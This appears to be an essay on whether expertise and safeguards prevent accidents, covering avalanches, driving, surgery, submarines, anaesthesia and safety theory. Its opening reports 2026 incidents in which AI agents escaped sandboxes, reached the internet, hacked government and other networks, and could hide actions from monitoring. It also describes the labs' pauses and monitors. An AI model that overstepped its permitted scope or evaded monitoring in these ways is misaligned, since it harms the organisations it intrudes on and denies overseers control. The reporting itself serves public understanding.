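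ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the revelations also included the hacking of an Australian government website. The introduction to California's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI's agents gained access to foreign government databases holding sensitive health information, but it doesn't name a country. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* notes that AI companies often disclosed such incidents weeks or months later, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them.

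According to the lawsuit, OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Only 27 of these cases were public, Infobae reports. Calculating an accident rate would require knowing how many tests OpenAI ran and what it counted as a loss of control. A spokesperson told NPR that California seemed to be targeting OpenAI alone for a problem that all the big AI developers had found. Two days after California sued, Arizona's attorney general announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI and other AI companies over agents that may have entered banks' networks, according to Soha's *Arizona điều tra OpenAI về AI agent tự hành* (2026).

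### The pauses and what followed

Anthropic paused its cyber evaluations and, for several weeks, its riskier training on unreleased models. By 31 August it had resumed the evaluations and most of the training, but some high-risk training environments had not yet been reviewed. It now asks outside testers to check before every evaluation that the sandbox is closed, to confirm that each task can be solved, and to use monitors that end a run if an agent leaves its permitted scope.

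After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused one form of training for the latest models it meant to release. It also began requiring staff to pause the activity behind any of the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This means that an unproven danger can now stop a run, though it did not stop Challenger's launch.

The new measures did not prevent another incident. On 20 September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access during training. On 25 September OpenAI announced that it was pausing the training of its most advanced models, and on 23 October it disclosed that it had resumed on 1 October. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* gives the company's figure of 11 days, while California counts five. The difference probably depends on whether the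 count starts from the incident or the announcement.

While training was paused, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its own defences. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and faulty settings that let them escape from sandboxes and reach the internet. OpenAI says it fixed these before training resumed, and that none gave agents an easy way to reach the internet without its monitors noticing. By late October it had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

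The same report describes a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems that METR and Redwood had carried out earlier that year. They found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

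## What has lowered accident rates: training, experience, equipment and inspection

The accidents described so far cannot show whether expertise makes people safer, because accident records leave out the accidents it prevented and how dangerous each job was. Suppose an expert halves the risk of any job she does, but her employer gives her jobs ten times as dangerous as a novice's. She will have five times as many accidents per job as the novice, and someone who only counts accidents may conclude that her expertise does harm.

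To find out whether training or experience helps, researchers have to compare people who have more of it with people who have less, count the safe days as well as the accidents, and allow for differences in the work. Few studies do all three. In those that come closest, surgeons with more practice have fewer patient deaths and pilots with more practice have fewer crashes, but skilled drivers do not seem to be any safer than less skilled ones.

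### Trained skiers in avalanche terrain

On 12 January 1993, three skiers left the marked area of the Vail resort in Colorado. They had just finished a two-day avalanche course and were confident they could find safe skiing. The ski patrol had warned them of dangerous conditions, and they could see fresh slides nearby. They chose a steep gully where the wind had piled up snow and set off an avalanche that killed one of them.

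McCammon (2004), in *Heuristic Traps in Recreational Avalanche Accidents*, reviewed 715 American accidents from 1972 to 2003. For each party, he counted how many of seven signs of danger were present, such as an obvious avalanche path, recent heavy snow or a published warning. Nearly three quarters of the accidents happened with three or more signs present. Of the 484 parties whose training he could establish, 43% included someone with formal avalanche training, and these parties had not faced significantly fewer signs than the others.

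Parties with advanced training took more risk on familiar slopes, where they accepted about as many danger signs as parties with little or no training. Formally trained parties also took more risk if they had met other people on the mountain, while untrained parties took slightly less. McCammon blames rules of thumb that work well in daily life, such as treating a familiar place as safe.

McCammon's earlier study, *The Role of Training in Recreational Avalanche Accidents in the United States* (2000), is more favourable to training because it also counted precautions, such as carrying rescue beacons and shovels and exposing only one person at a time. For 344 accidents, he divided the typical number of danger signs by one plus the typical number of precautions, and compared the result with that of untrained parties.

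| Highest training in the party | Danger signs (median) | Precautions (median) | Relative risk score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Aware of avalanches, no course | 2.0 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| Basic course | 2.6 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| Advanced training | 2.1 | 3.4 | 0.5 |

People with advanced training took three times as many precautions but faced no fewer danger signs. People with a basic course, like the skiers at Vail, faced the most danger signs. The score is only a rough index because the formula counts a shovel the same as any other precaution, even though a shovel helps to dig someone out and does not stop the slope from sliding.

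Neither study can show whether training prevents accidents, because both leave out the parties that had no accident. In a hypothetical sample of 1,000 trained and 1,000 untrained parties, training might keep most people off the worst slopes, so that avalanches catch 10 trained parties and 40 untrained ones, all with three danger signs present. The accident records would show equal exposure in both groups, even though training had cut the accident rate by three quarters.

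McCammon acknowledges that avalanche victims may be unusually prone to poor decisions, but he writes that formal education apparently did not make the victims less likely to have accidents. His data cannot establish this, though they do show that many trained people went onto slopes with obvious signs of danger. A later critique, *Rethinking the heuristic traps paradigm in avalanche education*, argues that the avalanche community overlooked limitations McCammon had clearly stated and that courses now teach his ideas too vaguely to be of much use.

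### Racing drivers on public roads

A study of racing drivers avoided the main weakness of the avalanche research by starting from a list of skilled people, whether or not they had crashed. In the early 1970s the US road safety agency was considering a "Master Driver's License", which would have given privileges to drivers of proven skill. Williams and O'Neill (1974) tested the assumption behind it in *On-the-road driving records of licensed race drivers*. They obtained the names of people in Florida, New York and Texas who held a national licence to race sports cars, and looked up their records on ordinary roads.

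One study compared 447 racing drivers in three states with 1,053 other drivers of the same sex and similar age (described in Heesch and Ng's 2017 research review, *Association between driver training, involvement in four-wheeled motor sport, and crashes on public roads*). The racing drivers had more crashes per person in every state, although the difference in Texas could easily have been due to chance. They also had significantly more speeding offences in all three states.

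Racing drivers said they drove further than the other drivers, which would lead to more crashes even if they were equally safe per mile. Evans (1991), in *Driver Behavior*, a chapter from his book on traffic safety, reports that the extra distance did not explain all of the difference in crashes. He adds that the study cannot show why the rest occurred. The racing drivers may have used their skill to drive more aggressively, or racing may attract people who take risks anyway and would have crashed even more often without the skill.

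Studies of courses for ordinary licensed drivers have had similar results. Heesch and Ng concluded that advanced courses in vehicle handling do not improve road safety and may harm it. They found limited evidence that teaching drivers to anticipate hazards and judge their own abilities encourages safer driving. They also warned that many evaluations used poor comparison groups or followed drivers for too short a time.

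### Risk compensation

Risk compensation is one explanation for these results. People who feel safer may accept more risk, trading some of their extra safety for speed, convenience or enjoyment.

A small increase in speed can cancel the benefit of training. Suppose a driver travelling at 72 km/h takes one second to react, then brakes hard and stops in about 49 metres. If training cuts her reaction time to 0.7 seconds, she stops 6 metres sooner. But if she now feels able to drive at 78 km/h, she again needs about 49 metres, and a collision at that speed would involve 17% more energy than one at 72 km/h.

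Evans notes that most driving is "self-paced", meaning that drivers choose how difficult to make it. Risk compensation should therefore matter less for bus and tram drivers, who have to follow a route and a timetable and so have less opportunity to use their skill to drive faster. Some evidence supports this. A long study of bus and tram drivers in Helsinki found that those who did better on tests of driving-related abilities had fewer crashes, and a study of bus drivers in Calgary had a similar result. A British study pointed the same way but was statistically inconclusive.

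The strongest form of the theory, called risk homeostasis, holds that people offset every gain in safety and return to the level of risk they prefer. McCammon's earlier study fits this poorly, because the trained parties took extra precautions without an equal increase in danger signs. But the study covered only accidents, so it is weak evidence against the theory. The racing study supports the theory just as weakly, because nobody measured how the drivers behaved before they learned to race.

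Risk compensation also requires people to notice that they are safer and to benefit from taking more risk. A plant worker who pours uranium solution into a narrow vessel gains nothing by pouring it less carefully, and the vessel's shape protects him even if he does. Safety gains from such equipment are therefore harder to lose than gains from a skill that lets people attempt more.

### Surgeons and pilots with more practice

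Surgery provides some of the best evidence that experience saves lives, because hospitals record the patients who survive as well as those who die. *Surgeon volume and operative mortality in the United States* (Birkmeyer, Stukel and colleagues, 2003) covers all 474,108 patients who had one of eight heart, blood vessel or cancer operations in 1998 and 1999 under Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older Americans. It compares surgeons by how many of these operations each performed in a year, and adjusts for differences between patients.

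For all eight operations, patients were more likely to die if their surgeon did the operation less often. The odds of death with a low-volume surgeon were 1.24 times those with a high-volume surgeon for lung resection, and 3.61 times for pancreatic resection. If 5 in 100 pancreatic patients of high-volume surgeons died, that would mean about 16 in 100 for low-volume surgeons. For aortic valve replacement, California Healthline's *Mortality Rates Lower Among High-Volume Surgeons, Study Finds* gives death rates of 10.2% for surgeons who did 22 or fewer a year and 6.1% for those who did 42 or more.

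Busy surgeons often work in busy hospitals, which may have better intensive care, so Birkmeyer and colleagues asked how much of the hospitals' apparent advantage came from the surgeons. The surgeons accounted for all of it in aortic valve replacement, about half in several other operations, and 24% in lung resection. In lung surgery, most of the benefit of a busy hospital seems to come from something other than the surgeon's own practice.

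These results do not prove that practice caused the lower death rates. Doctors may send more patients to surgeons who are already good, so skill may lead to volume as well as volume to skill. Insurance claims also contain little detail about how ill each patient was. Sahni, Dalton and colleagues (2016), in *Surgeon specialization and operative mortality in United States*, found that for six of eight procedures, patients were less likely to die if the procedure made up a larger share of their surgeon's work, even among surgeons who performed it equally often.

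Li, Baker and colleagues (2003) reported a similar benefit for pilots in *Age, Flight Experience, and Risk of Crash Involvement in a Cohort of Professional Pilots*. They followed 3,306 American commuter and air-taxi pilots, aged 45 to 54 at the start, for about ten years. The pilots had 66 crashes in 12.9 million flying hours. Those who began with 5,000 to 9,999 hours of experience had a 57% lower risk of crashing than those with fewer than 5,000. Experience beyond 10,000 hours brought no clear further benefit.

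Here too, some of the difference may come from selection, since weak pilots may leave the profession before reaching 5,000 hours, and experienced ones may get better aircraft and routes. But the researchers counted crashes per hour flown, so differences in flying time alone do not explain the result. Practice very probably helps surgeons and pilots, although we cannot tell from these studies exactly how much.

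### When experience teaches the right lesson

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein had long disagreed about experts. Kahneman had studied errors of judgement, and Klein had studied skilled decisions by people such as firefighters. In *Conditions for intuitive expertise* (2009), they agreed on two requirements for trusting an expert's intuition. The work must contain cues that reliably indicate what is happening or what will follow, and people must have enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn those cues.

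Without these conditions, people can still become confident in their judgement. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to tell which patients would develop typhoid. He examined their tongues without washing his hands, so he was infecting them, and each new case confirmed his intuition. Kahneman and Klein conclude that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether his judgement is right.

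They also point out that a professional may have real expertise in some tasks and not in others. Their two requirements divide hazardous work in the same way, often within one profession:

| Task | Are the cues regular? | Is the feedback prompt and clear? |
|---|---|---|
| Landing an airliner | Yes | Yes, after every landing |
| Recovering from a stall at high altitude | Yes, though other alarms may obscure them | Almost never, outside a simulator |
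| Operating on a patient | Mostly | Bleeding shows at once, infection days later |
| Judging whether a snow slope is safe | Partly | No, because most bad decisions do no harm |
| Handling a slow-acting poison | Yes | No; Karen Wetterhahn felt nothing for about three months |
| Deciding whether a damaged shuttle part is safe | Poorly understood | Misleading, because the crews kept returning |

Long experience can make someone overconfident, as it can for skiers who cross avalanche slopes. If a slope in dangerous condition slides once in every 50 crossings, a skier who crosses such slopes 20 times has about a two in three chance of never setting off an avalanche. He may reasonably feel that he has learned to judge snow, but luck alone could have produced the same record.

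Surgeons and pilots get much of their feedback from nonfatal problems, such as a leaking stitch or a hard landing. Where serious failures are too rare or too slow to learn from, organisations have to get feedback in other ways, such as by rehearsing emergencies, testing equipment or inspecting the work. The US Navy has relied heavily on inspection to keep its submarines from flooding.

### SUBSAFE after the loss of Thresher

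The nuclear submarine Thresher sank during a deep test dive on 10 April 1963, killing all 129 people on board. The Navy never established the exact cause. *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003), testimony to Congress, describes what the Navy thinks happened. A pipe joint failed and seawater flooded the engine room. Spray caused short circuits that shut down the reactor, so the submarine lost propulsion. The crew tried to blow water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air, but moisture in the air system probably froze and blocked the pipes.

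The submarine Thresher had about 3,000 brazed joints exposed to the full pressure of the sea. At her last overhaul, the shipyard tested 145 of them with ultrasound, then a new technique, but only as far as it could without delaying the vessel. Of these, 14% were below standard. If the rest were similar, she went to sea with more than 400 substandard joints. An article from the U.S. Naval Institute reports that Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, had judged the original deep-dive procedure unsafe and had it changed before the fatal dive. Expert concern had therefore improved the dive procedure but had not led to a check of every joint.

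The Navy set up its submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, within two months. It covers only what keeps water out of a submarine and lets it recover from flooding. Other programmes deal with reactors, fires and weapons. For every part it covers, SUBSAFE requires evidence that the design, material, manufacture and testing met the requirements. Workers sign for what they have done, other people review the records, and the Navy keeps them for the life of the submarine. If anyone later opens a certified system, that work must go through the same process.

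Sullivan stresses that there is no certification without such evidence, "no matter who did the work or how well it was done".

Three separate parts of the Navy's submarine organisation must take part in certifying a submarine before it can go to sea. The programme manager, who is also responsible for cost and schedule, presents the evidence. A technical authority sets the requirements and must approve any exception. A safety and quality office audits the work. Each can stop the certification until the problem is resolved. At Thiokol in 1986, by contrast, managers could overrule the engineers and approve the launch themselves.

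SUBSAFE itself deteriorated. In the mid-1980s, audits and a senior review group found that people had grown complacent after years of success and had begun to treat the standards as goals instead of requirements. No accident had exposed the problem. The Navy had already made the safety office independent in 1985, and the loss of Challenger made the review more urgent. Staff must now also take annual training in which they hear a recording of a submarine's hull collapsing.

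By Sullivan's count, the Navy lost 16 submarines to noncombat causes from 1915 to 1963, about one every three years. In the next 40 years it lost one, Scorpion, which sank in 1968 with 99 men on board. Scorpion was not SUBSAFE certified, and by October 2003 the Navy had never lost a submarine that was. If the old rate had continued, the chance of losing no more than one submarine in 40 years would have been about 1 in 40,000.

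Luck therefore cannot explain the improvement, but SUBSAFE does not explain all of it either. The U.S. Navy's own history of earlier losses includes two submarines rammed by other ships in the 1920s, which the programme would not have prevented, and one that went below its test depth in 1941. Submarines, navigation and crew training also changed greatly between 1915 and 2003. Sullivan himself says the evidence suggests that SUBSAFE would not have saved Scorpion. If so, the programme also does not explain why there have been no further losses like it.

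His office set SUBSAFE's technical requirements, so he had reason to present it favourably, though he volunteered its failings of the 1980s. SUBSAFE probably made flooding much less likely, but the comparison of 16 losses with one seems to exaggerate its effect. The Navy achieved this without knowing exactly why Thresher sank. It knew of several weaknesses that could each have contributed and corrected them all.

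### Safer anaesthesia without a settled theory

Anaesthetists made their work much safer while scientists still disagreed about how general anaesthetics cause unconsciousness. From about 1900, the leading theory was that the drugs work by dissolving in the fatty membranes of nerve cells, because the drugs that dissolve best in oil are generally the most potent. Franks and Lieb (1984), in *Do General Anaesthetics Act by Competitive Binding to Specific Receptors?*, showed that ordinary anaesthetics inhibit a firefly protein even when no fat is present. Researchers have since found several proteins in nerve cells that the drugs affect, but they still dispute how these effects combine to cause unconsciousness.

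Anaesthesia was quite dangerous in the mid-twentieth century. *A Study of the Deaths Associated with Anesthesia and Surgery* (Beecher and Todd, 1954) examined nearly 600,000 anaesthetics at ten American hospitals and attributed about one death per 2,680 anaesthetics mainly to the anaesthesia. Many later accidents had simple causes. For *Preventable Anesthesia Mishaps* (1978), Cooper and colleagues asked anaesthetists to describe errors and near misses, much as Fitts and Jones had asked pilots. Human error accounted for 82% of the 359 incidents they collected. Common examples were a breathing tube that came loose, a wrong gas setting and a mixed-up syringe.

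Engineers have made some of these errors difficult or impossible. On many anaesthetic machines, each gas has its own pattern of pins, which fit only the holes on a cylinder of that gas, so a tired anaesthetist cannot easily attach nitrous oxide where the oxygen should go. The pins do not help if a supplier has filled the cylinder with the wrong gas, so machines also measure the oxygen the patient is about to breathe.

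Other devices monitor the patient. A pulse oximeter shines light through a finger to estimate how much oxygen the blood carries, and a capnograph measures carbon dioxide in the breath, which soon disappears if the breathing tube is in the wrong place. In 1985 Harvard's teaching hospitals adopted minimum monitoring standards that required an anaesthetist to stay in the room throughout, check the patient's blood pressure and heart rate at least every five minutes, and monitor breathing and circulation continuously.

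In *Prevention of Intraoperative Anesthesia Accidents and Related Severe Injury through Safety Monitoring*, Eichhorn (1989) found ten major accidents in 757,000 anaesthetics given to relatively healthy patients at these hospitals before the standards, and one in 244,000 afterwards. The rate fell by about two thirds, but with so few accidents this is weak evidence. If the underlying risk had not changed, there would still have been about a one in five chance that no more than one of the eleven accidents would fall in the later period.

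The size of the overall fall is also uncertain. *To Err Is Human* (2000), a report by the US Institute of Medicine, stated that deaths from anaesthesia had fallen from about 1 in 5,000 in the early 1980s to between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 300,000. Lagasse (2002) disputed this in *Anesthesia Safety: Model or Myth?* and estimated a rate of about 1 in 13,000 from the hospital records he studied. Much of the disagreement arises because researchers include different patients and attribute different deaths to the anaesthetic. Even Lagasse's figure is about a fifth of the rate Beecher and Todd found, although hospitals now operate on many patients who would once have been too ill for surgery.

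A large trial of the pulse oximeter, the best-known monitor, did not show that it saves lives. In *Randomized Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry in 20,802 Patients*, Moller and colleagues (1993) randomly assigned patients to have an oximeter or not. Staff noticed low oxygen 19 times as often with the device, but the patients had no fewer deaths or complications overall. At a rate of 1 in 13,000, anaesthesia would have caused only one or two deaths among all these patients, so the trial was far too small to detect even a large reduction in such deaths. Better drugs and longer training arrived over the same decades as the monitors and standards, and nobody has reliably separated their effects.

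Anaesthesia nevertheless shows that people can control a hazard without fully understanding the technology that creates it. Anaesthetists did have to understand how patients die. They knew that the brain survives only minutes without oxygen, and they learned which errors could cut off the supply. That knowledge meets the first of the six conditions for control, that people know the mechanism of harm, and it does not require a theory of consciousness. When a breathing tube comes loose, the anaesthetist needs an alarm and enough time to reconnect it.

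## How safety science explains the failures

The US Navy made its submarines safer by correcting every weakness it could find, even though it had not settled why Thresher sank. Safety scientists look for a more general explanation of why precautions fail, partly so that organisations can find weak precautions before an accident. They agree that blaming the last person to touch the controls explains little, but they disagree about whether better people or more safeguards can prevent every accident, and therefore about how much expertise can achieve.

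### Reason's Swiss cheese model

After classifying errors, James Reason asked why only a few of them lead to disaster. According to *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020), his best-known idea, the Swiss cheese model, began as a sketch on a paper napkin in a pub in 1987. John Wreathall, a nuclear engineer, drew overlapping planes to represent the layers of a system, and Reason added the holes. Rob Lee, an Australian air safety investigator, later suggested depicting the layers as slices of Swiss cheese.

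Reason (2000) argues in *Human error* that hazardous technologies have several layers of defence, such as alarms, automatic shutdowns, trained people and procedures, and that every layer has holes, which open, close and move. Harm usually gets through only when the holes in many layers briefly line up. Some holes come from active failures, the errors and violations of people in direct contact with the hazard, and usually close again soon. Others come from latent conditions and may stay open for years. Reason wants organisations to concentrate on latent conditions because people can find them in advance, whereas the exact form of the next error is hard to foresee.

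The Idaho criticality accident of 1978 fits this account well. An inspector could have found the leaking valve, the missing alarm and the outdated procedure beforehand. The shielding layer had no hole, and it protected everyone. The model explains less about Louis Slotin's accident, because he relied on a single barrier, his own hand.

Reason also writes that "it is often the best people who make the worst mistakes". He gives no figures for this, so the pattern may exist only because the best people get the most dangerous work.

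The safety engineer Nancy Leveson, whom Larouzee and Le Coze quote, objects that the model assumes that the barriers are independent and that the holes line up partly by chance. A common cause can also stay hidden from anyone who checks the barriers one by one. Suppose a plant has four barriers, each out of action 5% of the time. If they fail independently, all four are out of action together 1 time in 160,000. Now suppose the plant is badly short of staff 1% of the time, and each barrier is then out of action half the time. The barriers do slightly better on other days, so each still averages 5%. All four are now out of action together about 1 time in 1,600, or 100 times as often, but an inspector who looked at each barrier's record separately would see no change.

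This objection applies more to the picture than to Reason's text. He explains that decisions by managers and designers can provoke errors and weaken defences, and a single decision could easily do both. But many people know only the picture. Larouzee and Le Coze describe a 2005 survey of health professionals who said they were comfortable with the model. Only about half understood that the arrow through the holes led to a possible accident, and only 30% recognised an active error as one of the holes.

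The model also doesn't help identify which holes mattered. Reason himself wrote in 2000 that Chernobyl's operators had "switched off successive safety systems" and so triggered the explosion, although INSAG had withdrawn most of that account in 1992.

### Perrow's normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow, in *Normal Accidents* (1984), came to a more pessimistic conclusion. He developed his theory after the accident at Three Mile Island, and it rests on four premises:

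1. Nothing that people design, build and run is perfect, so equipment, procedures and operators will sometimes fail.
2. In a system with complex interactions, two or more small failures can combine in a way that nobody anticipated and that baffles the operators.
3. If the system is also tightly coupled, meaning that one event leads to the next too quickly for people to intervene, the trouble spreads before anyone understands it.
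4. Extra warnings and safeguards make the system more complex, which creates new ways for failures to combine.

Perrow concludes that a system with both properties will eventually have an accident even if everyone does their job well. He calls this a system accident, and normal because it is an inescapable part of the system, however rare. If such an accident could kill hundreds of people, he thinks society should abandon the technology, cut it back sharply or redesign it.

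Perrow's encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* explains how Three Mile Island, his leading example, fits his theory of normal accidents. Four things failed, and operators could easily have handled any one of them alone. Three had failed before, and the fourth was a newly installed safety device. The operators followed their training, which made matters worse. About two hours into the accident, someone who had just arrived saw what the others had missed, and that person's understanding kept the whole core from melting.

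Few of the cases in the earlier sections fit as well. A rough classification shows why:

| Case | Interactions | Time to act once trouble began | Earlier warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slotin, 1946 | Simple | Less than a second | Daghlian's death |
| Idaho, 1978 | Several separate faults | About a month | Analysts had identified dilution as a danger |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Complex | Seconds | Tests of the rods in 1983 |
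| Challenger, 1986 | Fairly simple | Almost none after ignition | Years of O-ring damage |
| Air France 447, 2009 | Complex | About a minute | Similar events on other flights |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | Complex | Days | Agents' messages, noticed in May |

Perrow does not count Challenger and Chernobyl as normal accidents, because in his view designers, managers and workers made large mistakes and both accidents were clearly avoidable. His publisher's summary of the book mentions Chernobyl because a test of a new safety system helped cause the explosion. The test's role illustrates the fourth premise, but it does not mean the accident was inevitable.

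Flight 447 comes closest to a system accident. After ice blocked the probes, most of the equipment behaved as its designers intended, but the combined effect confused the crew. However, airlines already knew about the icing and were replacing the probes. The table doesn't measure how common system accidents are, because accidents involving well-informed people probably have more warnings than most.

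Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, accept that complexity and tight coupling increase risk but reject Perrow's conclusion. They think he considers only one engineering remedy, redundancy, meaning backup parts and extra protective devices. Such additions can cause accidents. At the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, melting part of the core. But engineers can also replace a dangerous material, remove unneeded connections or leave more time between events. The narrow vessels in processing plants made criticality less likely without adding any device that could fail in a new way.

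Perrow also recommends redesign, and he notes that most risky systems have become simpler or more loosely coupled over time. The difference is that he doubts this can always be done at a price people will pay.

### What aircraft carriers do differently

Other researchers, many of them at Berkeley, studied organisations that do dangerous work but seldom have serious accidents. They argued that good organisation can make up for fallible people, even in demanding conditions. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1998) examined US Navy aircraft carriers, where crews launch and land jets on a short, crowded deck.

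Rochlin and colleagues report that the Navy performs very well on aircraft carriers even though the crews are young and largely inexperienced. This finding challenges the view that safety depends mainly on experienced individuals. Half of a carrier's officers leave each year, and about every 18 months it has to rebuild its working organisation from scratch. Air traffic control and electricity companies, by contrast, emphasise long training, stable teams and accumulated experience.

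Much of the knowledge seems to lie in the organisation's routines. At least three people control the setting of the arresting gear that stops landing aircraft, and a senior officer oversees them. Crews constantly rehearse failures. Orders normally come down the hierarchy, but the experts on the spot take control in an emergency.

Even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing, but Dulac and colleagues point out that a junior sailor cannot order one. If the sailor aborts a landing unnecessarily, the pilot usually flies another circuit. Any organisation can give a novice the same power at little risk, as long as stopping is safe.

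Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later turned such research into five maxims for managers. *High reliability organizations* (2019), a commentary on their work, lists watching for signs of unexpected outcomes, learning from near misses and making full use of people's expertise among them. They warn managers against replacing the advice of more expert subordinates with their own judgement, as Thiokol's managers did on the night before Challenger's launch. Deferring to expertise would not have saved Slotin, who was the expert and made the decision himself.

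Researchers who study only safe organisations cannot tell which habits make them safe, because less safe organisations may have the same habits. Accident studies have the reverse problem, since they examine only failures. The definition of high reliability is also loose. Karlene Roberts, one of the researchers, would include an organisation that could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but did not. By that definition, an airline with 1,000 flights a day would qualify within weeks, even if it crashed once a month.

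Dulac and colleagues add that the organisations studied were not really complex and tightly coupled. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft far apart and divide the sky into sectors, so they have time to correct mistakes. In peacetime, an aircraft carrier can cancel flying in bad weather. Dulac and colleagues also say the carrier landing accident rate is high compared with many other high-risk activities. If they are right, the research on these organisations does not refute Perrow, because his theory already expects most of them to be fairly safe.

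### Sagan's test on nuclear weapons

In a 1993 study of accidents and near misses in the US nuclear weapons system, the political scientist Scott Sagan asked whether normal accident theory or high-reliability theory better explained each incident. Perrow reports that high-reliability theory explained them less well. Training was often ineffective, and the organisations frequently failed to learn from accidents or learned lessons that could do harm. Sagan attributed this partly to the limits of what people can know and think through, and partly to groups that put their own interests ahead of safety. He later argued that backup devices can do more harm than good.

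Sagan's study is a better test than most in the field, because he applied both theories to the same incidents and studied a system whose safety record seemed excellent. But Perrow had an obvious interest in the result, and near misses can support either side. They show that safeguards failed, as Perrow would expect, but also that something stopped the failure in time, which the high-reliability researchers were trying to explain. The study cannot settle how much of the good outcome was luck.

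Members of the high-reliability school replied that they had described how some organisations work safely and had never promised an end to accidents. Many researchers now treat the two theories as complementary. This view is sensible, but it does not settle whether a nuclear arsenal or a reactor can be safe enough for as long as people keep it.

### Rasmussen's drift towards the boundary

Jens Rasmussen's 1997 account deals with change over time, which a model of fixed barriers leaves out. Workers have some freedom in how they do a job and tend to choose ways that take less effort, while managers press for ways that cost less. Both pressures move practice towards the limit of safe operation, and usually nobody can see that limit until somebody crosses it. Every day without an accident makes the latest shortcut look safe. Dulac and colleagues stress Rasmussen's point that this movement is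 not random, so people should be able to predict and perhaps control it.

The Tokaimura accident fits the pattern closely. At each step the company or its workers chose an easier way of doing the job, and they discovered the limit of safe operation only when the tank became critical. Karen Wetterhahn's accident doesn't fit, because she did not drift towards danger under pressure of cost or workload.

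A similar process can involve many people who never meet. Rasmussen analysed the 1987 Zeebrugge ferry accident and found that separate groups had made decisions about the ship's design, harbour, cargo, passengers and timetable. Each decision could look reasonable to the people who made it, but nobody saw how the decisions combined. An expert in any of these subjects could have done good work and still helped cause the ferry to capsize.

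If Rasmussen is right, Leveson's objection to the Swiss cheese model becomes more serious, because a demand to save money will tend to weaken maintenance, staffing and inspection at the same time. The delay before an accident hides this weakening. Dulac and colleagues argue in their analysis of Columbia that cuts in safety work seemed harmless for years, and that the resulting false confidence encouraged further cuts.

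### Leveson's account of accidents as failures of control

Leveson starts with the crash of Mars Polar Lander, in which no part broke. The landing legs produced a false signal as they unfolded during the descent. The programmers had been told that such a signal meant the spacecraft had landed, so their software shut down the engines too early. The legs and the software both worked as specified, so more reliable parts would not have helped.

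She concludes that safety is a property of the whole system and that accidents result from inadequate control. An organisation has to set limits on what the system may do, such as not shutting down the engines before touchdown, and enforce them through control loops. In each loop, a controller (a person, a computer or a group of managers) has a model of the process's present state and how it responds. The controller uses the model to choose a command, the command changes the process, and sensors or reports send back information that should correct the model.

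Control can fail at any point in the loop. If the model is wrong, the controller may issue a command that would be right in the situation he believes he is in but is dangerous in the real one. The likely course of events on Flight 447 shows how this happens:

1. The process: the aircraft was stalling, so the pilot needed to lower the nose.
2. The model: he apparently believed that the aircraft was flying fast enough, and perhaps that it could not stall.
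3. The command: he kept pulling the nose up, which made the stall worse.
4. The feedback: the stall warning stopped when the measured speed became very low. When he lowered the nose, it started again, so the correct action seemed to be the wrong one.

An angle-of-attack display might have broken this loop by giving him information that conflicted with his belief, but better hand-eye coordination would not have.

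Leveson places such loops inside larger ones, in which airlines control how crews work and regulators control airlines. These larger loops failed in a similar way before the crash, when airlines, Airbus and regulators kept trusting a procedure that crews seldom used.

Cook and Woods describe studies in which Sarter and Woods also found that inaccurate mental models contributed to pilots' problems with cockpit automation. The pilots had trouble working out what the system was doing and what it would do next.

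Leveson's terms can also make an ordinary fact sound like an explanation. Dulac and colleagues write that Challenger's O-rings did not adequately control the release of gas, which means only that the joint leaked. Leveson's account is more useful when it leads an investigator to ask what a controller believed and which report could have corrected that belief.

### What would more expertise achieve?

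None of these accounts implies that expertise is useless. They differ about what limits it:

| Account | Likely effect of more expertise |
|---|---|
| Reason | Fewer errors, though never none, and more benefit if experts look for latent conditions |
| Perrow | Fewer ordinary accidents, but little protection against system accidents |
| High-reliability research | A large benefit, if the people who know can act |
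| Rasmussen | A benefit that pressure to save money or effort may use up |
| Leveson | A benefit where it corrects a wrong model, but little where feedback is missing |

Most of these statements can be true together, but Perrow and the high-reliability researchers disagree about redundancy. An extra person checking the arresting gear on an aircraft carrier is a safeguard, but an extra device in a reactor may start an accident nobody anticipated. Dulac and colleagues think the two schools reached opposite conclusions because they studied different kinds of system. This suggests asking, before adding a safeguard, whether it could fail in a way that disables something else.

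Researchers also disagree about when experts should depart from rules. Dekker and Pitzer (2015), in *Examining the asymptote in safety progress*, cite field studies in which expert judgement was key to safe work, because no procedure covers every situation. They add that strict compliance has sometimes killed people. The criticality accidents show the danger of departing from rules. At Chelyabinsk-70, an experienced specialist trusted his judgement over a basic rule, and he and his colleague died.

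Dekker and Pitzer rightly say that broken rules in accident reports prove little, since people also break rules on days when nothing goes wrong. It does not follow that breaking rules is safe. Departing from a rule is easier to defend when the expert can see the result of each step and undo it, but neither was possible once the reflector had come too close.

### Can anyone test these theories?

Reason admitted that his model is "irrefutable by standard scientific methods". No crucial experiment could make anyone reject it, and he said he had never meant it as a scientific model of that sort. Larouzee and Le Coze defend it as a useful way for people in different jobs to discuss an accident. They also suspect that commercial rivalry motivates some of its critics, since accident models help consultants sell their services. The critics' motives don't affect whether their criticisms are correct.

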